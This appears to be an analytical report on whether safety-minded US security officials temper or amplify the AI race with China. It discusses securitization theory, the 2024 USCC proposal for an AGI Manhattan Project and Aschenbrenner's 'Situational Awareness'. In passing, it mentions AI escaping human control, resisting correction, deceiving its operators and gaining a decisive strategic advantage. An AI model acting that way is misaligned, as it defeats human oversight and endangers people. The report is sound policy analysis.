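# Do safety-minded officials in defense and intelligence calm or strengthen the AI race with China?

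## What is the dispute, and what would count as an answer?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and many American politicians, officials and company heads say the two countries are in a race. A smaller group in Washington starts instead from the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some of them have taken posts in US defense, intelligence and national security agencies, or in the commissions and think tanks that advise those agencies.

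People who share the fear disagree about whether such officials temper the race or amplify it. The question is whether the talk of a race, and the policies it supports, end up weaker or stronger than they would have been without these officials. The disagreement sharpened in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

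### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. A program that only spots tanks in satellite pictures is not AGI, however well it does so. One that could also draft a treaty to limit tanks and write the software to monitor the treaty would come much closer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or group of people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

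A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The usual example is an AI that could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, so its owner would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. Whether any AI could do this is in dispute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that decoys, randomised movements and other countermeasures would defeat such a search. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken fear of such an AI could still start a war.

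Race framing describes AI development as a contest with China that one side must win. Senator Chuck Schumer, quoted in Lawfare, used this framing when he said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a fuller version that he finds in Washington, which holds that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, so the United States should build as fast as it can and keep chips from China.

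Critics of race framing usually object that it sets off a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose Washington funds an enormous AGI program purely as insurance. Beijing sees the data centers but has to guess at the motive, so it starts its own program, which Washington takes as proof that it was right to begin. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that us-versus-them language wins government support for AI at home but also gives China a reason to join the race.

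### The case that insiders temper the race

Much of what Washington believes about Chinese AI is wrong or unproven, and an informed official could do the most good by correcting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool its computing power, which a state-led AGI effort would need. American companies have told officials otherwise. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Nothing suggests that this official worried about AI catastrophe, but a well-informed insider who does might scrutinize such claims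 in the same way.

People who favor going into government to reduce AI risk also argue that safety-minded officials can press for testing. *AI policy in the US government*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, warns that people who go in for this reason will mostly work with colleagues who do not put AI safety first. Supporters see that as the reason to go, because an agency may well deploy a system untested if nobody in the room asks for a test. They also argue that an official who thinks both countries could lose control of AI has a reason to keep talking to Beijing when relations are bad, which an official who sees only a contest may lack. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* lists reducing the risk of an AI arms race among the aims of such careers, but that is poor evidence that they achieve it.

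This argument takes for granted which beliefs about China need correcting. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, interprets Beijing's behavior differently. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he notes that the Politburo has held a session devoted to AI and that Xi Jinping treats it as a strategic technology. An insider could study the evidence honestly and end up more alarmed.

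### The case that they amplify it

Security agencies exist to deal with adversaries, and a warning that AI might escape everyone's control does not name one. The warning gets further with China in it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy analyst Samm Sacks told Transformer. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes what he takes to be this drift at work: around 2021 and 2022, a concern with the misuse of advanced AI by anybody turned into a concern with China in particular, and with what China might do if it reached AGI first. (Scholars of international relations have a name, securitization, for the process by which an issue comes to count as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.)

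The best argument that safety-minded officials strengthen the race is that they try to convince others that superintelligence is possible, and nobody races toward a technology they regard as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues observe that officials who dismiss superintelligence will underrate the danger of rogue AI, but will also have less reason to attack a rival's program before it succeeds. Officials who hear the safety case may accept that AI will be immensely powerful but discount the warning that nobody yet knows how to control it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that such officials would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

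On this view, the officials' authority makes the race worse, because a senator finds it harder to discount a claim about the race when it comes from a scientist with a security clearance and nothing to sell than when it comes from someone selling software.

The job may also change an official's views. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* points out that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever their own positions, and an official who does this for years may come to share the outlook behind the policies. In Washington, it is awkward to believe both that AI will transform the world and that beating China to it is not urgent, and dropping the second belief is easier than defending it. This is plausible, but it still needs cases of officials whose views changed this way.

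### Who counts as a safety-minded insider

In this report, a safety-minded insider is someone who holds or has held a government security post and whose concern about catastrophic AI risk is on record. Jason Matheny is a clear example. According to Transformer, he researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he worked at the National Security Commission on AI and in the White House science office.

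Chhabra is harder to classify. On the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast, he says the problem of making AI systems behave as intended is really important, and he supports government testing of new models. He also argues for a longer lead over China. He said all of this while working for a company that would profit from that lead. His government job was to coordinate competition with China. He may have cared about both safety and competition all along, or come to care about one of them later, and his public statements can't show which one motivated him in office.

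People's funding is a poor guide to their opinions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks, has funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington think tank) and a fellowship that places AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices. It also funds Transformer, as the article discloses. Open Philanthropy is among the donors to the RAND initiative behind Kreps and colleagues, yet in the first essay of that collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to AGI might make the world more stable.

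Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. Most White House jobs and many in defense and intelligence require a security clearance, so a memo in which an official argued for caution or speed may stay secret for decades. The public record is mostly speeches, testimony and finished rules, and officials have to defend a finished rule even if they opposed it.

For this reason the documented cases mostly involve people at the top: White House advisers, members and staff of commissions, and heads of think tanks. We can learn much less from them about junior analysts in defense or intelligence agencies. A White House coordinator can put AGI on the agenda of several departments at once, while an analyst drafts a paragraph that three layers of managers may cut. The analyst is less able to start or stop a race. She may also adopt her agency's outlook faster, because she has less standing to resist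 it. 80,000 Hours holds that junior people can make a big difference because decision makers defer to experts. Yet it generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, and it recommends few posts in the Defense Department, where it sees "significant potential for harm". This career advice isn't based on any measurement of people's influence.

### What could change, and compared with what

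"The race" runs together three things that an official might affect: what the government says about China, how fast it pushes AI forward, and how much care it takes. They need not move in the same direction. The Cold War offers an example in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025): American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis in the middle of an arms race with the Soviet Union. (The work goes on to complain that talk of a race with China now serves as an excuse for throwing those methods out.)

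The second Trump administration is a more recent example. The president writes that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his officials have promised to clear away regulation. Yet the administration has also allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China, so Rendall and colleagues conclude that it has not raced consistently. According to Chhabra and his host, it has also begun to ask for tests of powerful models before release and has held some models back, which its speeches alone would not show.

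A single policy can also have conflicting effects. If the United States blocked all exports of AI chips to China, Chinese AI developers would slow down, but relations would get worse, perhaps dangerously so. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in which the American team did this and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That ruling was the moderator's judgement and isn't evidence of what Beijing would do. The export ban would also increase the American lead, and American developers could use part of that lead for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument for a "healthy lead" in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead helps only if the government that holds it wants to use it for safety.

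An official who backed the chip ban would amplify the race in the sense used here, because race framing supports denying chips to China, but she might still have made a catastrophe less likely. Evidence that insiders amplify or temper the race therefore doesn't show whether they do harm or good. Experts disagree even about the risks of speed. Kreps thinks that a long, murky approach to AGI invites miscalculation between states, while Miles Brundage, in the next essay of the same collection, thinks that haste drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

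Each side also has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the insiders. Chhabra asks the right sort of question about chip exports when he writes, "What if there had been no controls in place?" That question addresses the effect of the policy. To credit or blame the officials, one also has to ask whether the policy would have been adopted without them, and who would have held their jobs. If the likely replacement was an equally hawkish official with no interest in testing, then even a hawkish insider may have made policy somewhat more careful.

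Many others also promoted the race framing, which weakens the case that safety-minded people amplified it. Transformer traces American fears of losing to China back to Beijing's 2017 AI plan and shows companies using those fears to argue against regulation from 2018. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) records that by 2020 the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer was warning of a "digital arms race with China". Trump's advisers still talk of a race even though several of them reject the idea that AGI is near, so the framing evidently doesn't depend on that belief, which safety-minded people are supposed to have spread. Safety-minded people may still have added the more specific idea that AGI is the finishing line.

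The opposite claim, that insiders calm the race, has the same problem, because people outside government were also correcting the record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Killer Apps* (2019), which said that the arms race narrative misrepresents the risks from AI and creates new ones. An insider deserves credit only for what such outsiders could not have done, such as changing a draft before it became policy. The best evidence would be a record of an insider doing this, or a comparison of two similar offices, only one of which employed a safety-minded official. Without either, an account from a colleague who disagreed with the insider and had no reason to flatter her is worth more than her own.

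## How does an issue become a matter of national security?

Officials can strengthen or weaken the idea of an AI race only at the points where talk becomes policy. Scholars of securitization have tried to identify those points since the 1990s. Some study speeches in which a person with authority declares a threat and listeners accept the claim. Others study offices where security professionals routinely turn new problems into threats. The reasons a safety-minded insider would matter depend on which group is right.

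### Security as something people do with words

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something instead of describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. In the same way, Wæver argues, an official who calls a development a security problem claims a right "to use whatever means are necessary to block it". His clearest example is communist Eastern Europe, where rulers could call unrest or contact with the West a threat to the state and then respond without following the ordinary rules.

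Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. Suppose the secretary of defense tells a Senate committee that China will soon have an AI that can shut down the American power grid, and asks to skip the usual rules on buying weapons. The secretary is the speaker, or "securitizing actor", and the committee is the audience. China's AI is the threat, and the United States is the "referent object", the thing that needs protection. Skipping the rules is the exceptional measure. The book describes such measures as going "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). The threat doesn't have to be military. The book also covers the environment, the economy, society and politics, according to Critical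 Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

So far the secretary has only made an attempt, or "securitizing move." Léonard and Kaunert explain that such a move becomes securitization when the audience accepts it. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI was also a securitizing move. The 1998 book sets a fairly low bar for success. The audience has to believe enough of the claim that somebody could justify emergency measures, even if nobody adopts them. Other scholars require that the measures be adopted. The difference matters because a senator can repeat a warning about China in every speech and still vote against paying for an AGI program. An insider who convinced that senator would have amplified the talk of a race but not the policy.

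Wæver compares securitization to raising a bet, because a failed attempt can weaken the speaker's position. Eastern Europe's rulers had relied for decades on their power to declare a threat, but in 1989, when they needed it most, nobody at the top wanted to be the one to call for order. On a smaller scale, an official who tells Congress that AGI is two years away and turns out to be wrong could lose credibility with her colleagues the next time she gives a warning. Sometimes it is wiser not to make the claim. Wæver gives the example of Finland, which was careful not to call Soviet pressure a security problem when it could do nothing about it.

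In Wæver's early essay, a security problem is whatever elites declare it to be, so the audience has little role. Thierry Balzacq objected in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that speakers have to fit their claims to what listeners already feel and to the events of the day. Americans would probably have been more receptive to a speech about Chinese AI in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon had just drifted across the United States, than a year earlier. Balzacq also distinguished an audience's moral support from its formal support, such as a vote in parliament. Most Americans might agree with the speech, but the government couldn't fund a data center until Congress voted the money.

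### Security as a profession's daily work

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, criticizes the Copenhagen School for looking only at what dominant people say, and only at the moment when they intervene. Much of a security agency's work involves no such moment, and the French political scientist Didier Bigo built his own account on this. In a 2002 article on immigration, he argued that the professionals who manage risk and fear earn legitimacy by fighting terrorists, criminals and spies, and then transfer it to other targets, such as people who cross borders. They don't have to give speeches about the survival of the nation to do this. In later work, Bigo notes that this kind of fear leads to "lists of persons of interest". Such a list could grow if officers stop the people on it, record the stops in a database, and then cite the number of stops when they ask for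 a longer list.

*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, including Bigo, 2010) describes security as a set of routines, tools and know-how that people can follow without planning anything. Since the 1970s, police forces have worked more abroad and soldiers more at home, and the paper attributes this more to agencies competing over who does what than to any dramatic change in crime. But its claim that any attempt at maximum security always provokes maximum insecurity goes too far. Measures that stop thieves from copying a dangerous AI model might do so without making anyone less secure.

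American agencies have begun to take up AI in a way that fits Bigo's account. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) report that the Department of Homeland Security has become more involved partly through its Office for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction. People there already know how to look for weapons and for whoever might use them, so they will probably approach AI the same way. For example, an analyst whose boss sends back incomplete forms might write "China" in a box marked "adversary." She would have helped to make AI a contest with China without mentioning a race. In *The Politics of Insecurity*, Huysmans describes security policy in general as gradual in this way, with earlier developments shaping later ones.

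If Wæver is right, an insider matters as a speaker with authority. Researchers would look for her influence in hearings, briefings and commission reports, and would need to find out who believed her and what they did next. The head of a think tank would have a great deal of influence and a junior analyst almost none.

If Bigo is right, the junior analyst may matter more, because her superiors will later base what they say on the forms she fills in. But she has less freedom than her job title suggests. Anyone in her job would get the same form, so hiring someone who worries about AI catastrophe changes little unless she changes the form. For example, she could add a question about whether an American system under test might escape its operators' control. That could help temper the race, and its effect might last longer than that of any speech.

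Probably both speeches and routines turn issues into security matters, and a commissioner's speech often builds on years of routine paperwork. But Bigo's account, which emphasizes routines, is much harder to check in this case because the paperwork, unlike the speeches, mostly stays secret. It also makes it unclear which officials to hold responsible, whereas Vuori, who defends the speech-act reading, wants to hold people responsible when they present something as a security threat. This difference matters here because the dispute over safety-minded insiders is largely about blame and credit.

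### Can critics of a threat help to create it?

If words help to turn something into a security issue, then a scholar who writes about security may contribute to that, even as a critic. Jef Huysmans called this the normative dilemma of writing security and discussed it most fully in a 2002 article. He had migration in mind. A book arguing that migrants are no threat still discusses migrants in terms of threats. Wæver had noticed the same problem in debates about immigration and national identity, where a writer either tells frightened people that they are mistaken or joins in as a "co-securitizer".

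Even officials who want to calm the AI race can help turn it into a matter of national security. For example, an analyst might join the Pentagon and write a memo showing that China has no crash program to build AGI. Her readers might be relieved, then ask her for an update the next year. She would have corrected a false belief, but she would also have made the question of a Chinese AGI program a standing item on their agenda.

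It is hard to say how much harm this does, because Huysmans's dilemma is a theoretical argument without measurements. An academic article presumably has a tiny effect. An official's memo could have a larger one, since it carries the authority of her office. But silence can also do harm. If everyone who doubted the story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 had avoided the subject, intelligence officials would have heard about it only from Sam Altman, who wanted funding from them. So the dilemma is a good reason for insiders to choose their words carefully, but not to stay silent.

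Wæver's remedy is desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. He thinks people can do this only by dropping the language of security, and that arguing for a better kind of security won't work. His model is the détente of the 1970s, when Willy Brandt's West Germany tried to reassure the communist governments so that they would have fewer excuses for treating every contact with the West as a threat. Wæver concedes that this policy did not itself bring down the regimes in 1989, though he thinks it softened them.

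The founders of securitization theory preferred ordinary politics from the start, as Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* points out. They thought it better to treat religion as religion and the environment as the environment, rather than as security issues. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a powerful model as a product that might be dangerous. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug and aircraft makers follow similar rules, which can be imposed without declaring an emergency. However, Pentagon officials are badly placed to push for this approach, because the most useful thing they could do might be to hand the work to the Commerce Department, and giving up work rarely leads to promotion.

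The closest precedent Wæver discusses is the environment. In the 1980s activists began to call environmental damage a security threat, because the label attracts attention and money. Wæver advised against this because nobody intends the damage, whereas security is traditionally about one actor trying to impose its will on another. The label also invites centralized state responses when other remedies might work better, and encourages people to think in terms of us and them. Because people expect threats to come from abroad, they overlook their own share in the problem.

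His last point applies well to AI. American companies build most of the world's leading models, so an official who presents runaway AI as a foreign danger draws attention away from the American laboratories where it is perhaps most likely to happen first. His point about intention applies less well, because people who fear losing control of AI fear that it could pursue its own goals and resist correction, which is much closer to hostile intent than a warming ocean is.

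Other scholars deny that securitization is always a mistake. Rita Floyd proposed three tests in 2011: the threat must be real, the thing under threat must deserve protection, and the response must suit the threat. Emergency controls on an AI that had already evaded its operators might pass these tests. A rush to build a stronger AI would be much harder to defend, at least for anyone who thinks haste increases the danger. But people disagree about whether AI meets the first test, that the threat be real. Paul Roe argued in 2012 that exceptional measures need not shut out legislators and public debate, though critics of securitization tend to assume they do. Even Wæver allows, at the end of his essay, that securitizing an issue may at times seem necessary.

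### Protecting humanity or protecting a country

The referent object can be something larger than a country, such as humanity. In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver called securitization on behalf of such an object macrosecuritization. A macrosecuritization can also combine many smaller fears into one larger one. During the Cold War, Washington could treat a coup in a small country or a Soviet satellite launch as part of a single struggle.

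Buzan and Wæver doubted that humanity could compete with nations for people's loyalty over the long run. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest this may be because a nation usually has a clear rival, which reminds the nation's members who they are. The political theorist R. B. J. Walker, whom Wæver quotes, gave a related reason in 1990: the state is a political category and humanity is not. In practice, humanity has no senate to vote for emergency measures and no army to carry them out.

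Nathan Sears asked in a 2023 dissertation why states so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he blames rivalry between great powers. When governments see a danger mainly as a matter of national security, they put their own power ahead of humanity's survival, and the attempt at macrosecuritization, or treating the danger as a threat to all humanity, fails. The early atomic age shows how this can happen. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would give up its own bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Each government could agree that atomic war threatened mankind and still regard the other's plan as a trick. By 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

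Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons for national reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, so national securitization can be a step toward protecting everyone. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for years.

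Suppose an official tells a Senate committee, "We may lose control of advanced AI, and humanity might not survive it." The obvious response would be for the United States and China to agree on limits, let inspectors into each other's data centers and pool their research on how to control such systems. Chinese scientists working on the problem would be colleagues, and American laboratories would need as much monitoring as Chinese ones. The Center for AI Safety described the threat this way in 2023, when it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

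Now suppose she says instead, "We may lose control of advanced AI, and the United States might not survive it." Senators can do more with this warning because they have agencies that can respond to it. They might order tests of American models or fund protection for the power grid, neither of which requires a race. But somebody on the committee will ask whose AI she means. If she answers that Chinese companies are careless, the natural next step is to deny them chips. If she says that only a stronger AI could stop a rogue one, the senators may decide to build it first. The threat has now shifted from AI to China, although her warning was about protecting the United States throughout.

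This suggests that the choice of referent object matters less than the choice of threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reach a similar conclusion. A government that only wants to protect its own citizens also protects people elsewhere when it makes AI developers prevent their systems from helping with biological weapons. Even a measure against China can have this effect. If the United States forced its companies to guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained AI) against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. But appeals to humanity can justify some drastic measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop someone from using a technology to destroy civilization.

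### How scholars have applied the theory to AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also studied how American institutions write about AI. They took twenty-five texts by government bodies, technical experts and news outlets, marked passages with thirty codes such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted them. They distinguish the language of threats, in which there is an enemy and an urgent need to act, from the language of risks, in which officials manage a danger over many years.

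The two kinds of language came mostly from different offices. "Regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codings in Biden's executive order, and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, "regulation" made up about 3 percent and "militarization" about 11 percent. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up almost 44 percent.

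Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate largely explains its language. The president may matter too, since most of the threat-heavy texts date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive. The mandate explanation is plausible and fits Bigo's view. Congress had asked the commission to study national security, so its members would probably have written about adversaries whatever they privately feared. One member, Jason Matheny, is on record as concerned about existential risk, but counting words can't show whether he argued for different language. It also can't show whether the report's readers believed it, which is what makes a securitization succeed on the Copenhagen account.

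In most texts by experts outside government, the thing to protect was humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as national securitization because he sets out to protect the "free world" and presents China as a leading threat to it. They add that he has founded an AI investment firm, which may affect his views. They themselves work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, and recommend that governments use the language of risks and gradually bring AI into ordinary policymaking.

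In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it makes dialogue between countries harder and may start the race it describes. They argue that a race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and would increase the danger of conflict. Even winning would be risky, in their view, since one group would then hold a great deal of power. They discuss what could happen and do not test whether anyone sped up because of such talk. But the paper shows that people with safety concerns were arguing against race framing six years before the commission made its proposal.

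Neither Wæver nor Balzacq says much about people who overhear a speech. Buzan and Wæver later defined securitization as building a shared understanding within a political community (quoted in Stritzel 2007). But when an American official warns Congress about Chinese AI, Beijing can read the transcript. Werner notes that China is also an audience for the AI companies' lobbying. A speech could therefore fail to persuade the Senate and still convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to dominate them.

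Chinese leaders also have their own reasons to present AI as a security matter. Jinghan Zeng argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central leadership does so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival. An American official who avoided all talk of a race would remove one of Beijing's reasons to hurry, but the reasons Zeng describes would remain.

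## Where did the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project come from?

Americans had been talking about an AI race with China for seven years when the commission proposed its Manhattan Project in November 2024. For most of that time, the talk had little to do with AGI. Companies and defense officials cited competition with China to argue for more money or fewer rules. The idea that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead for good caught on in Washington later, and owes more to people who worried about AI safety. The commission combined this idea with the older appeals to competition with China.

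### The race before AGI

In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo beat China's top player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators describe the defeat as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission (USCC) recounts this in the technology chapter of its 2024 report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*.

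The plan alarmed Washington in turn. One of the first American responses that Transformer quotes is a sponsored article in The Atlantic, in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Sputnik came up again in January 2025, when the United States, like China before it, took its rival's success as proof of its own weakness. Schumer told the Senate that people were calling a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" for AI, according to Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

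American companies soon used the Chinese plan to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate because a consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned the senators that if they restricted American work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates this argument to the mid-2010s, which may be before the Chinese plan existed. If so, the plan only strengthened an argument that companies were already making.

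In 2019 Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell software to the armed forces, pushed for a larger AI budget, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, and both companies won large contracts. These figures, which Transformer reports, show that the companies gained from the framing of AI as a race, but the Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway, since armed forces are usually keen to buy new technology.

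The idea that the US is in an AI race with China came close to being official doctrine in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI published its final report. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some members' employers stood to profit from the spending. Another member, Jason Matheny, later worked on chip export controls in the Biden White House.

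One safety-minded insider helped produce an influential document about the race. But he was one of fifteen members of Schmidt's commission, and the alarm about China would very probably have been in the document without him. The commission was mostly concerned with weapons, chips, engineers and research money, and it did not ask for a crash program to build AGI.

### Who kept the story going

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the most detailed account of who spread the idea of an AI race with China. It traces how technology companies used the race to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu set out much of the argument in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Liu's evidence there is mostly public statements in newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government,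 which Liu compares with what the speakers stood to gain and what specialists say about Beijing's plans.

OpenAI, for example, mentions China more than thirty times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and brings it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright on the material that companies use to train AI. Wang was more direct. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War."

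Evidence like this shows who repeated the story and who profited from it, but not who believed it or whether Wang, a general or anyone else influenced a senator's vote for a bigger budget. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also not neutral, because he has argued against race framing since 2018.

Liu describes two groups that want nearly opposite things. The first had influence under Biden and included Schmidt, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Anthropic. Its members tended to take AGI seriously and wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The second has influence under Trump and includes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies. It wants fewer rules at home and American technology in use worldwide. Everyone involved claims to be beating China, but Anthropic would do it by withholding chips and Nvidia by selling them, so the race can't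 be the basis for choosing between the two policies.

Most people worried about AI risk belong to the first group. Liu was criticizing a network that shares a funder, Open Philanthropy, with Transformer, which makes this part of the account easier to believe.

Liu writes that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials became increasingly interested in the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Writers on AI risk had discussed these ideas for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the last one to warn that if the first superintelligence can overpower everyone, people may get only one chance to give it good goals. In Washington, the same idea became a reason to develop AGI before China did.

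This debt is hard to measure because the AI companies and the people worried about AI overlap. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace founded Anthropic. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" in which democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they need, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND. His proposal could be company lobbying or the sincere view of a man who fears AI, and it may well be both. OpenAI's Sam Altman was talking to intelligence officials about AGI and China in 2017, long before these ideas were popular.

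Still, responsibility can be roughly divided. Companies, the Pentagon and politicians of both parties made the general case that America must beat China at AI, and they would have made it without help from people worried about catastrophe. Those people contributed more to the belief that AGI is the goal of the race. In a separate article, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But that term covers companies, politicians and safety researchers alike, so the conclusion doesn't show how much each contributed.

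### A safety researcher's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of someone with an AI safety background who argued for a government AGI project. He had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and in June he published *Situational Awareness*.

He began by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of an AI that does AI research, and the copies might make a decade's progress in a year. The result would be superintelligence. He thought a country that had it even a year or two before its rivals could defeat them as easily as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

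He thought the AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the model weights, and that no start-up should control something so dangerous anyway. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028 and run some kind of AGI project. The government would not need to own the companies, and might deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to controlling superintelligence, a problem he considered unsolved but solvable. He hoped to use part of a "healthy lead" over China for safety work. If a model began to deceive its operators, a government two years ahead would have time to stop and investigate, while one only two months ahead would not. He also said that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Soon after the essay came out, he launched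 a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He would profit from the construction he recommended, but we can't tell from that whether he believed in it.

The commission may have arrived at its proposal independently of Aschenbrenner's essay, which appeared five months earlier. The commission and Aschenbrenner both wanted the government to pay private companies to reach AGI before China, but anyone who thinks about the original Manhattan Project may arrive at that arrangement. The commission had also been studying technological competition with China before the essay appeared. In February 2024 it held the hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, on which its technology chapter draws. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who says he put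 the idea to his colleagues, explained his reasons to Axios (2025) without mentioning Aschenbrenner.

If the commissioners did borrow from the essay, they left out most of its safety argument. Their recommendation contains nothing about protecting model weights from theft, controlling a superintelligence or using a lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner also held no government post, so even if he did influence the commission, that would be evidence about safety researchers who write essays, not about safety-minded insiders.

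### What the commission asked for

The commission sent its report to Congress on November 19, 2024. It made 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and the first was that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

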